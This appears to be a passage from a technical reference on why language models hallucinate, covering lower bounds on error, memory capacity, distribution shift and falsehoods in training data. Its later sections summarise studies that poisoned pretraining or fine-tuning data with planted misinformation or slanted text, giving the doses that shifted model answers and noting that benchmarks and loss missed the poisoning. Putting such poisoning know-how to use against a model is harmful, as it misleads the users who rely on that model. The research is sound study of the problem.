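err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · (average of err_iiv(t) over t)

Some threshold does at least as well as the average, which proves Theorem 4. Every err_iiv(t) is at least opt(G), which proves Theorem 3.

The calibration term δ disappears because a random threshold counts each response in proportion to its probability. With the fixed threshold, all that matters is whether the probability exceeds 1/K, so the bound needs δ to account for the lost information. If every prompt has exactly C − 1 wrong answers, the averaged inequality is an equality.

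For Model B, which answers "1 January" for every unseen person, Theorem 1 gave a useless bound of −0.0047, but Theorem 4 gives B's exact error rate if IDK is not an option. In that case, C is 365 and B's IIV error is 0.15 at every threshold below 1, so the bound is 2 × (364/365) × 0.15 = 0.2992.

The argument fails if the model can abstain. Rejecting the right answer then counts against the classifier even when the model would have said IDK, so the proof bounds only the sum of the error rate and the abstention rate. Model C, which always abstains on unseen people, satisfies this bound with no errors.

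### A model with too little context

Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Kalai and colleagues consider two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with two possible responses, "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so a trigram model assigns the same probabilities to the responses after both prompts. If it gives "her mind" probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, so its average error rate is ½ for any q.

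Theorem 3 gives the same number. Any thresholded trigram classifier accepts "her mind" after both prompts or after neither, so it is wrong for one of them. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(G) = ½. With C = 2, the bound is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Theorem 1 gives no positive bound for two-choice questions like these.

A longer context would help where more data would not, because the model would need the previous eight words instead of two to use the first word of these sentences. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² sequences of eight words, and a training sample can contain only a tiny fraction of them. A longer context therefore lowers opt(G) but requires far more training data.

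### Letters, tokens and reasoning

Letter counting is a modern example of a task for which a model is poorly suited. DeepSeek's models receive DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. To count the Ds without writing out intermediate steps, a model must have learnt which letters each token contains and combine that information before it answers.

Common words are the most affected. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that byte-pair encoding, the usual way of splitting text, builds tokens out of frequent chunks. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, measured an average of about 3.2 characters per token in its English inputs and 1.9 in random strings. An English word therefore gives a model less direct information about its letters than a random string of the same length.

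Writing out the letters avoids much of this difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word and checks each letter in turn, and Kalai and colleagues found that it counts reliably. The probability that such a model gives a particular answer is the total probability of all the chains of reasoning that end in that answer. The model can therefore produce answer distributions that the same parameters could not produce in a single step, so opt(G) can be much lower. Assuming that R1 and V3 had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 is a worse model for this task. V3's failure does not prove that models without reasoning cannot count letters, since a network could in principle memorise the spelling of every token.

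Leading models have improved at counting letters but were not fully reliable in the latest tests. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the most advanced models correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry", but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on slight variations, including misspelt and made-up words. It also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters. The failures come from hand-picked screenshots, so they don't establish an error rate, and all three companies have since released newer models.

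Spelling a word out doesn't guarantee a consistent answer either. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) reproduces a model's reasoning about the number of Rs in "strawberrry", spelled with an extra R. The model lists the letters and correctly counts four Rs, but its later output repeatedly expresses doubt about that count and at one point wrongly states that "strawberry" has two.

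### Seen but not learnt

A trigram model fails because no setting of its parameters distinguishes the two sentences. A more flexible model can fail because training never finds a good setting, or because its parameters can hold any one fact but not all of them at once. The IIV error registers these failures alongside missing data. In the notation of the proof of Theorem 1,

2 · err_iiv = p(Bottom) + 2 · D(Top ∩ E)

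Here p(Bottom) is the total frequency of the true answers to which the model gives a probability of 1/K or less. This total includes an answer's full frequency whether the sample omitted the answer or the model failed to learn it.

Suppose model A also has not learned the birthdays of some people in its sample, who make up another 10% of prompts. For them it spreads its probability evenly over all dates, as it does for people whose birthdays are absent from the sample. Then 2 · err_iiv rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the lower bound rises from 0.2945 to 0.3945. The true error rate is 0.3989. A bound based on the missing mass alone would still be about 0.30.

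If a model needs m exposures to learn a fact, the counting argument behind the Good–Turing estimate still works. If we set one training example aside, its fact appears fewer than m times in the rest of the sample exactly when it appears at most m times in the whole sample. The frequency of unlearnt facts is therefore roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears at most m times. For m = 1, this is the singleton rate. In the ten-birthday sample, needing two exposures raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, because Ben's two examples now count too. A better training method could reduce m, so this frequency, unlike the missing mass, is not a limit on every learner.

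The theorem is harder to apply to partly learnt facts. The table shows a model at three stages of training in the original birthday world.

| Stage of training | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates equally likely for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.9945 | 0.9973 |
| Right date at 5% for people in the sample | 0.30 | 0.665 | −0.3705 | 0.9642 |
| Sample fully memorised | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2945 | 0.2992 |

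In the middle row, the correct dates for people in the sample have passed the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts them. But the model produces them only 5% of the time, and δ measures the shortfall. Stopping there instead of finishing training more than triples the error rate and also removes the guarantee. The rescaling argument still holds in this case. Rescaling would lower the loss a great deal, and further training would probably do the same, but a developer who stops early doesn't get that improvement. If IDK were not an option, Theorem 4 would still guarantee an error rate of at least 0.2992 at this stage.

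### How many exposures a fact needs

Experiments with small models show a similar progression. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. They tested the model on wordings that had not appeared in its training data for that person, to separate knowledge of the facts from memory of particular sentences.

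The model quickly learnt how common each attribute value was overall. Its performance then stayed flat, at the level of an ideal model that has no information about individuals, before it began to learn who had which attributes. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A model on this plateau resembles the top row of the table, in that it is well calibrated but gives almost no correct answers.

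Zucchet and colleagues traced the plateau to the circuits that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts an attribute. When they trained a new model using attention patterns copied from one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. This is clearly incomplete optimisation, since the same architecture learned the facts when training continued. Making some people appear more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance prolonged it, probably through overfitting.

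As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Such answers push p̂(Top) above p(Top), while partly learnt facts push it below, so the two effects can partly cancel in δ. Zucchet and colleagues did not measure δ, so their results don't show which effect was larger.

Other studies count exposures directly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted fictional facts into the pretraining data of models with 360 million parameters and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. This agrees with earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models memorised synthetic facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures. Studies of natural text have reported slower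 learning, possibly because they count every mention of a person, including mentions that don't state the fact being tested.

The m in the estimate above is a simplification, because there may be no single moment at which a model learns a fact. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how often a fact appeared during training, in models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia.

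The number of exposures needed also depends on what else is in the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learnt almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the mixture, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture to 80% when they made up 40%.

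Longer training barely helped when biographies were a small share of the training mixture. At 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, and the same was true of the larger model after about 200 exposures. The smaller model could learn many of the same biographies when they made up more of the data, so its architecture did not prevent it from learning them.

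Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits and saves about 8.5 bits of loss each time the birthday comes up, so the average loss saved per bit of memory is roughly the birthday's frequency. A model that minimises its loss will use its capacity for patterns in web text as long as these save more per bit. All the biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at about the same point, which accounts for the sudden jump. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so a model should learn the common ones first and leave many rare ones unlearnt. Gu and colleagues predicted that the minimum frequency for a fact to be learnt would follow a power law in model size, and confirmed this for both their synthetic biographies and knowledge drawn from Wikipedia.

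This explanation implies that removing some facts can help a model learn others. Gu and colleagues found that training on a random subset of the biographies, each repeated more often, greatly increased the number memorised. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reports that Ye and colleagues (2026) also showed that pruning the data can make better use of limited memory.

### How much a model can store

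Researchers usually measure capacity in bits per parameter. In the standard test, described in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), they train models of different sizes on different numbers of synthetic biographies, with 100 exposures per person and varied wording, and calculate how many bits of the attributes each model reliably stores. Allen-Zhu and Li, who introduced the test, arrived at about 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

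Later estimates are of the same order:

- *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained GPT-style models on ever larger sets of synthetic sequences until the amount they memorised stopped growing, and found a limit of 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.
- *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that, with embeddings included, capacity rose from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per parameter, and was at least 2.0 once there were 1,560 facts or more.
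- *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters even for data with no statistical structure.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else and did not have to store the names. A language model also has to store grammar, other facts and everything else it uses to predict text, so it has less room for birthdays.

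Training can devote much less than a model's total capacity to a given set of facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, to recognise 10,000 valid identification numbers, and estimated that they stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) instead tested random sequences, using an adapter on another model, and measured 2.00 bits per parameter, which it treated as a lower bound because training was short. Parameter counts alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a model had room for a particular fact.

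### What limited memory does to answers

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a lower bound that combines missing data with limited memory. Every question in their setting has C possible answers, with the right one chosen at random, and all questions are equally common. The model has to answer and cannot abstain. Let s be the share of questions whose answers the model has seen, and b the number of bits of memory it has for each of those answers. Then, on average,

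err ≥ s · ε(b) + (1 − s)(1 − 1/C)

The second part is the error from guessing on unseen questions. In the first part, ε(b) is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions. It is the smallest ε for which

log₂ C − h(ε) − ε · log₂(C − 1) ≤ b

where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). When b is at least log₂ C, perfect recall is possible and ε(b) is zero.

The formula comes from a counting argument. There are Cⁿ possible lists of n answers, but a memory of nb bits has only 2^(nb) states, and each state can reproduce only one list. If a fraction ε of the entries may be wrong, each reproduced list is within the allowed error of about 2^(n[h(ε) + ε log₂(C − 1)]) true lists. The states must cover all Cⁿ lists, and taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the condition above.

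Suppose everyone in the birthday world comes up equally often, the sample covers 70% of people, and the model has 4 bits per birthday instead of the 8.5 needed. Then ε(b) is about 0.415, and the error rate is at least 0.7 × 0.415 + 0.2992, or about 0.59. Halving the memory roughly doubles the minimum error rate with the same training data. Like Theorem 3, the bound needs no calibration term because the model cannot abstain.

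More training data can make a model less reliable on each fact it has seen and still reduce its total number of errors. Wang and colleagues work out a case with 5,000 questions, ten possible answers to each, and 160 bits of memory. As the number of answers seen in training grows from 50 to 2,000, the lowest possible error rate on those answers rises from 1.1% to 78.7%, but the error rate across all 5,000 questions falls from 89.1% to 85.5%.

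In another experiment, Qwen and DeepSeek models were taught synthetic facts through LoRA adapters. They made more errors on these facts as the number of facts grew, though with larger adapters the rise began at a higher number. Accuracy dropped at a lower number of facts on rephrased questions than on direct ones. These results have the predicted shape, but they do not test the formula numerically, because nobody knows how many bits an adapter of a given size makes available.

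A model with limited memory gives confident wrong answers even when it could abstain, and forced guessing does not explain this. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* studies the problem in a setting where every claim absent from the training data counts as false, so there is no missing mass. True claims are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones. The model gives each claim a score for how likely it is to be true, and cross-entropy loss penalises low scores for true claims and high scores for false ones.

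The paper proves that the best strategy with limited memory is to give every true claim the same high score, give a fraction q of false claims that same score, and give all other false claims a score of zero. Forgetting some facts or giving doubtful claims intermediate scores uses the memory less well. The best strategy needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 10 bits per fact, about one false claim in a thousand gets the same score as the true ones. Raising the threshold for answering can't remove these errors without also rejecting every fact. Bloom filters, compact data structures for checking whether an item is on a list, similarly never reject a listed item but accept some unlisted ones.

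In a test of the prediction, two-layer transformers trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters gave some false strings scores as high as the true ones. The models used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-2B came within 14–22% of the minimum, both on random numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

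The bound in Theorem 1 can be far below the actual rate of errors of this kind. Each of Kalai and Vempala's lunches has a million possible descriptions, so storing one takes about 20 bits. A model with 10 bits per lunch can narrow each one down to about a thousand descriptions. If it chooses among them at random, it is wrong 99.9% of the time. But it gives each of them a probability far above the threshold of one in a million, so the classifier accepts the true description and wrongly accepts only a thousandth of the false ones. The bound is therefore about 0.001. As with the misspelt birthdays, one can restore the bound by leaving out of the test the errors that the model has already ruled out. With only the thousand remaining descriptions, it is close to 1.

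### Enough information but no efficient method

Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which the data contain enough information and a suitable model exists, but no known method can find that model in a reasonable time. Two people share a secret key, which turns messages into ciphertexts and back. The training data consist of questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a ciphertext, each paired with the correct message. The messages are uniformly random.

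With enough of these pairs, typically only one key fits them all, so in principle the sample determines every answer. A network with that key built in could decrypt perfectly, which makes opt(G) zero for any family that includes it. But a 128-bit system has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and if the system is secure, no efficient method does much better than trying them all.

To make "secure" precise, the paper says that a classifier β-breaks the system if its IIV error is at most (1 − β)/2. A coin toss has β = 0 and a perfect classifier has β = 1. If the model's own classifier does not β-break the system, then 2 · err_iiv is above 1 − β, and Theorem 1 gives Observation 2:

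err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(m − 1) − δ

Here m is the number of possible messages, and 2/(m − 1) is the size ratio. With 128-bit messages and β = 0.01, the error rate is at least 0.99 − δ. A model that guesses uniformly among the messages has δ = 0.

The example depends on the key being secret. In a public-key system that adds no randomness, anyone can check a proposed decryption by encrypting it and comparing the result with the ciphertext. A separate classifier could then solve the IIV problem perfectly while decryption remained hard, so the difficulty of classification would no longer explain the model's errors.

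## False training data and prompts unlike the training data

Real training text contains falsehoods, and users' questions differ from the prompts in the training data. Both facts violate assumptions behind the bounds described so far. Kalai and colleagues expect each to raise error rates but prove neither claim, and they consider the effect of false data self-evident.

### What false statements do to the bound

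Two lower bounds for false training data follow from arguments used earlier. They are this reference's own derivations and cover the case without prompts. Suppose false statements have total probability η under the training distribution, so p(E) = η instead of zero.

The simpler bound uses the total variation distance between p̂ and p, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of statements. If this distance is at most τ, the model's probability for the error set is within τ of η, so

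err ≥ η − τ

If 5% of the training distribution is false and the model is within 0.01 of that distribution, the model errs at least 4% of the time. The bound is useful only when the fit is this close. Model A, which guesses evenly for the 30% of people absent from its sample, is 0.2992 from p, so its bound is negative unless about 30% or more of the training distribution is false.

The other bound repeats the proof of Theorem 1. Draw the valid half of the IIV test from the true statements in p, scaled up so that their probabilities add up to 1, and draw the errors uniformly as before. Let q be the share of false training probability that lies in Bottom, the set of statements at or below the threshold, and let m be the same share for true statements. The argument for Top is unchanged, and the argument for Bottom becomes:

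1. The classifier wrongly rejects every true statement in Bottom, so 2 · D(Bottom ∩ V) = m.
2. The training distribution gives Bottom a probability of (1 − η)m + ηq, which equals m + η(q − m).
3. The model gives Bottom at least this much minus δ. Valid statements account for at most k/K of it, and the rest is error.

Adding the errors in Top gives

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv + η(q − m) − k/K − δ

With η = 0.05, q = 0.8 and m = 0.3, the new term adds 0.025 to the guarantee. Falsehoods raise the guarantee only if they fall below the threshold more often than truths do. This is probably true of one-off mistakes, which a model cannot predict, but not of a falsehood repeated on thousands of pages, which a model learns like any other common statement.

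Repeated falsehoods in the training data still cause errors, even when they lower the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate. Suppose a model makes unprompted statements about birthdays, each person is equally common in the training distribution, and 30% of people are absent from the training sample. The model reproduces the statements in its sample, including the false ones, at their training frequencies and spreads the remaining probability thinly over other dates. The table compares error-free data with two cases in which 5% of the training distribution is false.

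| Training data | q | Lower bound | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No falsehoods | – | 0.297 | 0.299 |
| One false birthday, repeated often | 0 | 0.282 | 0.334 |
| Many different false birthdays, mostly absent from the sample | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.334 |

The true error rate rises by 0.035 in both cases, but the guarantee falls by 0.015 when everyone repeats the same falsehood. The proof counts an error above the threshold as having a probability of only 1/K, however often the model produces it.

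One extra assumption fixes this, namely that the model gives the training falsehoods in Top the same total probability as p does. For any q, the new term is then η(1 − m) minus a correction that is negligible if those falsehoods are few compared with K. This adds 0.035 in the table's two noisy cases, which raises the lower bound to 0.332. The effect of false data therefore depends on whether models reproduce falsehoods at the rate they occur in the training data.

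If the training data contain false statements, a lower bound on factual errors may also fail to be a lower bound on ungrounded output. A model that repeats a myth from its training data makes a factual error, but its output is grounded in that data.

### How faithfully models copy falsehoods

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the model's probabilities for every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that copies the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution the same probability as all these wrong solutions combined.

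When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct one 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the figure being slightly below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. On problems absent from their training data, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct solution 54–57% when the errors were random and 49–51% when they followed the consistent rule.

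The assumption behind the repaired bound is therefore roughly right for consistent falsehoods in these experiments. The one exception was a false rule constructed differently. The correct solution got 55.6% against it, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this result. Models copied random errors less often than the errors appeared in their training data, but still gave them about 40% of the probability. The advantage for the truth may also depend on the subject, because correct arithmetic follows a predictable rule, while nothing makes a true birthday more predictable than a false one.

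These results also show why the method of measuring errors matters. Suppose half of the training statements about a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. It makes no errors on this problem if we take only its most probable answer, but it errs half the time if we sample from it, and the lower bounds concern sampling. Krestnikov withdrew several of his earlier claims because he had compared the truth with only one error at a time, which favours the truth just as taking the most probable answer does.

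Common misconceptions resemble the consistent false rule, because many people make the same mistake in similar words. Krestnikov makes this comparison with TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark on which models reproduced falsehoods common among humans. If models copy a misconception at its training frequency, collecting more web text won't remove it, because the new text will contain it about as often as the old.

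### Doses and effects

Other researchers have added falsehoods to a model's training data and measured how its answers changed. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. Some of the text gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The text ranged in style from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

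| Share of the added text that was false | Share of answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

At 50%, the models gave the false answer less often than the added text did, presumably because they had also learnt the right answers in their original pretraining. At every dose, roughly 25–35% of answers matched neither alternative, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones and the models did not become noticeably more hesitant. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for doses of 50–100%, but the detailed results support that figure only for the two highest doses.

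In these experiments, the added text covered only the tested facts. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a smaller share and real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over a range of matters, and had charged 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

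Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model further on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, and asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the copies trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 claims came in answers to those ten.

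The sample is small, and the three training runs on the false posts varied widely, with 5, 2 and 8 assertions in 12 answers. But no run in either comparison group produced more than one. The models often lost the false number but kept the story of the arrests, so a benchmark that checked only the number would have missed many of the errors.

Much smaller amounts can affect a model during its original pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a few slanted comparisons of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred new sentences that favoured the promoted company. For the largest model, the rate rose from 52.5% with clean data to 63.7% when slanted text made up 0.001% of the tokens,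 and to 71.2% at 0.01%. A further tenfold increase, to 0.1%, raised it only to 71.5%.

At the lowest dose, the effect was larger in bigger models, at 11 percentage points for the largest and 3 for the smallest. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then reduced it to about 2 points in both. These figures measure slanted preferences rather than false facts, so they are not error rates.

A share of all training text can be a misleading measure of a model's exposure to false text. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is roughly 520,000 tokens. Few other web pages compare the same two companies on the same points, so this text could be a large part of what the model read on the question. When either noise bound is applied to one type of fact, η should be the fraction of text about that type of fact that is false.

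Medical misinformation had an effect at a similar dose. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The prompts were adversarial, so the 4.8% figure does not measure how often the model would mislead an ordinary user.

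Tian and Rizoiu also found that planted falsehoods did not show up in the score on a broad benchmark. They trained one copy of a model on false capital cities and another on the true ones, then tested both on MMLU, which has 14,000 questions on 57 school and professional subjects, so a few false facts barely affect the average. The copy trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could explain.

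The loss on clean text is not a good detector either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of poisoned data. A 1% rise in perplexity corresponds to about 0.01 nats per token. As the first section showed, an excess loss of that size over a long document is compatible with almost any error rate.

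### Training on another model's errors

Text written by earlier models is another source of false training data. If a share s of the training distribution comes from an earlier model with error rate e, and the rest is true, then η = s · e. For example, if model A wrote a tenth of the data, η would be about 0.03.

The effect of these errors on the next model depends on whether the earlier model repeats the same mistake. Model A's guesses about an unseen person vary, whereas model B's repeated "1 January" looks like a well-documented fact. Krestnikov's results suggest that a new model would copy B's errors more faithfully than A's.

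Generated text can also make the singleton rate misleading. Suppose the training data don't contain Fay's true birthday but include five documents generated by model B that give a false one. Fay is then not a singleton, and by the usual count the sample covers her birthday. The singleton rate falls even though the training data contain no more true birthdays than before.

### Generating from a noisy list

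A separate branch of learning theory studies when a learner can stop making errors entirely despite false examples. It starts from a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024). In their setting, an adversary chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known countable list and presents its strings one at a time. After each string, the learner must output a new one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such list, some learner eventually outputs only valid strings. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) contrasts this with earlier results by Gold and Angluin, who showed that identifying the adversary's language is impossible for most such lists.

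*Generation from Noisy Examples* extends the problem to streams that contain invalid strings. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) defines the noise level as the number of invalid strings the adversary may insert. The learner does not know this number. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) also allows infinitely many invalid strings, and distinguishes streams in which their share shrinks towards zero from those in which it stays constant.

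If the training data can contain infinitely many falsehoods, some limit on them is necessary. Suppose the valid strings are either all the even numbers or all the odd numbers, and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. This list fits both languages equally well, since half of it is invalid in either case. Any number the learner outputs is invalid in one of the two languages, and more examples don't help. If the invalid share stayed clearly below half, the learner could identify the language by counting whether even or odd numbers were more common.

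This task differs from the setting of the lower bounds in two ways. The learner has unlimited time, so it can make any finite number of errors before it succeeds. Its output also only has to be valid and does not have to match the frequencies of the valid strings. In the even-number language, it could output ever larger multiples of 100 and never produce most of the valid numbers, which cross-entropy training would penalise heavily. A learner can therefore succeed at this task even if models that fit a finite sample and stay calibrated have a high minimum error rate.

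### A different mix of questions

Even with error-free data, a model's error rate depends on what people ask. Suppose the training prompts follow a distribution μ and users' prompts follow another distribution, ν. Theorem 1 places no restriction on the prompt distribution, so it also holds for ν if we compute err, err_iiv and δ under ν.

There is also a simple limit on how far the error rate can move. Let e(c) be the model's error rate on prompt c. Then

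err_ν − err_μ = Σ_c (ν(c) − μ(c)) · e(c)

Each e(c) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed the total of ν(c) − μ(c) over the prompts where ν(c) is larger than μ(c). That total is the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. The same argument limits how far the error rate can fall.

Suppose people absent from the sample make up 10% of training prompts but 50% of users' prompts. The distance between the two mixes is then 0.4. Model A has an error rate of 0.1 × 364/365, or about 0.10, on the training mix and about 0.50 on the users' mix. The increase of 0.399 is almost the maximum for that distance. The model's calibration gap is zero for both mixes, so the lower bound also rises, from 0.0945 to 0.4945.

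Other models lose that protection, because training keeps δ small only for the mix of prompts used in training. For example, an overconfident model might give a probability of 0.9 to the right date for everyone in the sample and to one arbitrary date for each unseen person. In both cases it spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the remaining dates.

| Share of prompts about unseen people | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | True error rate |
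|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0003 | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.399 | 0.096 | 0.55 |

On the training mix, the model's excess confidence about unseen people almost exactly cancels out its lack of confidence about the others, so it looks well calibrated. On the users' mix, the two no longer cancel, and the growth in δ offsets nearly all of the growth in err_iiv. As a result, the guaranteed lower bound barely changes even though the error rate nearly triples. To apply the theorem to users' questions, an auditor therefore has to estimate δ on a sample of those questions. The auditor also needs a valid answer to each question, sampled from p, which ordinary training text may not supply.

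Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when users' prompts differ from those in training. This is a reasonable guess about real use, but the theorem doesn't imply it. For example, model A's error rate would fall to about 0.01 if users asked about unseen people only 1% of the time.

### Rare people and the singleton rate

The singleton rate estimates the missing mass under the *training* distribution, so it may also be a poor estimate for a different mix of prompts. In the earlier example with ten birthday statements, the missing mass is 0.25, but five of the eleven people are absent from the sample. If users asked about all eleven equally often, about 45% of their questions would concern those five.

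We can correct the estimate if we know how the two mixes differ. Count each singleton c not as 1 but as ν(c)/μ(c), and divide the total by N as usual. This is a standard reweighting applied to the Good–Turing argument, and the average works out as before:

average share of users' questions that are unanswered = Σ ν(c)(1 − μ(c))^N

average weighted estimate = Σ ν(c)(1 − μ(c))^(N−1)

For the eleven people, these values are 0.50 and 0.53. The correction fails for prompts that never occur in the training distribution, because no sample can contain them. It is also unreliable when a few singletons have very large weights.

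Krestnikov cites measurements by Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showing that models are more likely to get a fact right if it appears more often in their training documents. A test about obscure people will therefore usually produce a higher error rate than ordinary use of the same model. That rate is accurate for users who ask about obscure people, but it overstates the errors that other users see.

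### Known facts in unfamiliar questions

Shift can also occur when the model has the answer but the question takes an unfamiliar form, unlike questions about people who rarely appear in the training data, where the model usually lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which they think may be unlikely in training data. This is doubtful because the riddle is famous. A version with *two* pounds of feathers would be a clearer case, since a model might repeat the familiar answer that they weigh the same. Kalai and colleagues also mention letter counting as a possible case of shift, but consider a poor model the more likely cause of those errors.

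Testing the same fact in more than one form can distinguish the two causes. Tian and Rizoiu did this with a game in which a fixed rule has to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only a language model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. The rule can correct one wrong answer. Because the rule is fixed, any difference between two models' results on the same set of cities comes from their answers.

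They trained eight models on statements that named a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital, the models preferred the false city in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to the false city in only 2.7–21.3% of cases, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than after matched training on true statements.

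Models that answered a direct question correctly did not reliably use the correct answer in decisions. In a run with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false city. In another experiment, Llama and Gemma models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most decisions that required them to write A or B.

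The Llama and Gemma result is good evidence of an effect separate from missing knowledge, because the models had just shown that they could give the answer. It is still unclear how much of the failure came from the unfamiliar question and how much from the further training, which can damage a model's ability to follow a required format. Churina and colleagues saw similar damage in one example, where a model trained on false statements often ignored instructions to answer in a fixed format such as yes or no.

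For the lower bound, an error rate measured on one form of question does not carry over to another. If the two forms have no prompts in common, the total variation distance between them is 1, so the limit derived above allows the error rate to change by any amount. A tighter limit would require assuming that the model treats related questions alike, and these experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

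### False premises and outdated facts

Some questions have no correct answer of the kind they ask for. Suppose a user asks what year a scientist won a Nobel Prize that she never won. If there are 100 possible years, all 100 are errors, and the valid responses are "I don't know" and a correction of the premise. The training text may never contain this question, in which case it does not determine p for that prompt. Theorem 1 still applies if we set p to any distribution over the valid responses, such as one that always corrects the premise.

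A model that guesses evenly among the years is always wrong. Each year has probability 1/100, which does not exceed the threshold, so 2 · err_iiv is 1, δ is 0 and the lower bound is 0.98. A model that always names the same year is also always wrong, but its δ is 1 and its lower bound is −0.01. Training on ordinary questions does not directly prevent these errors, because most people who ask when someone won a prize are asking about a real winner.

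Such an error can occur whether or not the model has learned who won. Asking it separately whether the scientist ever won the prize can help distinguish these cases. If the model correctly answers no but still gives a year in response to the original question, it had learned the relevant fact but didn't use it. If it answers yes, the error could come from missing knowledge or from a false statement in the training data.

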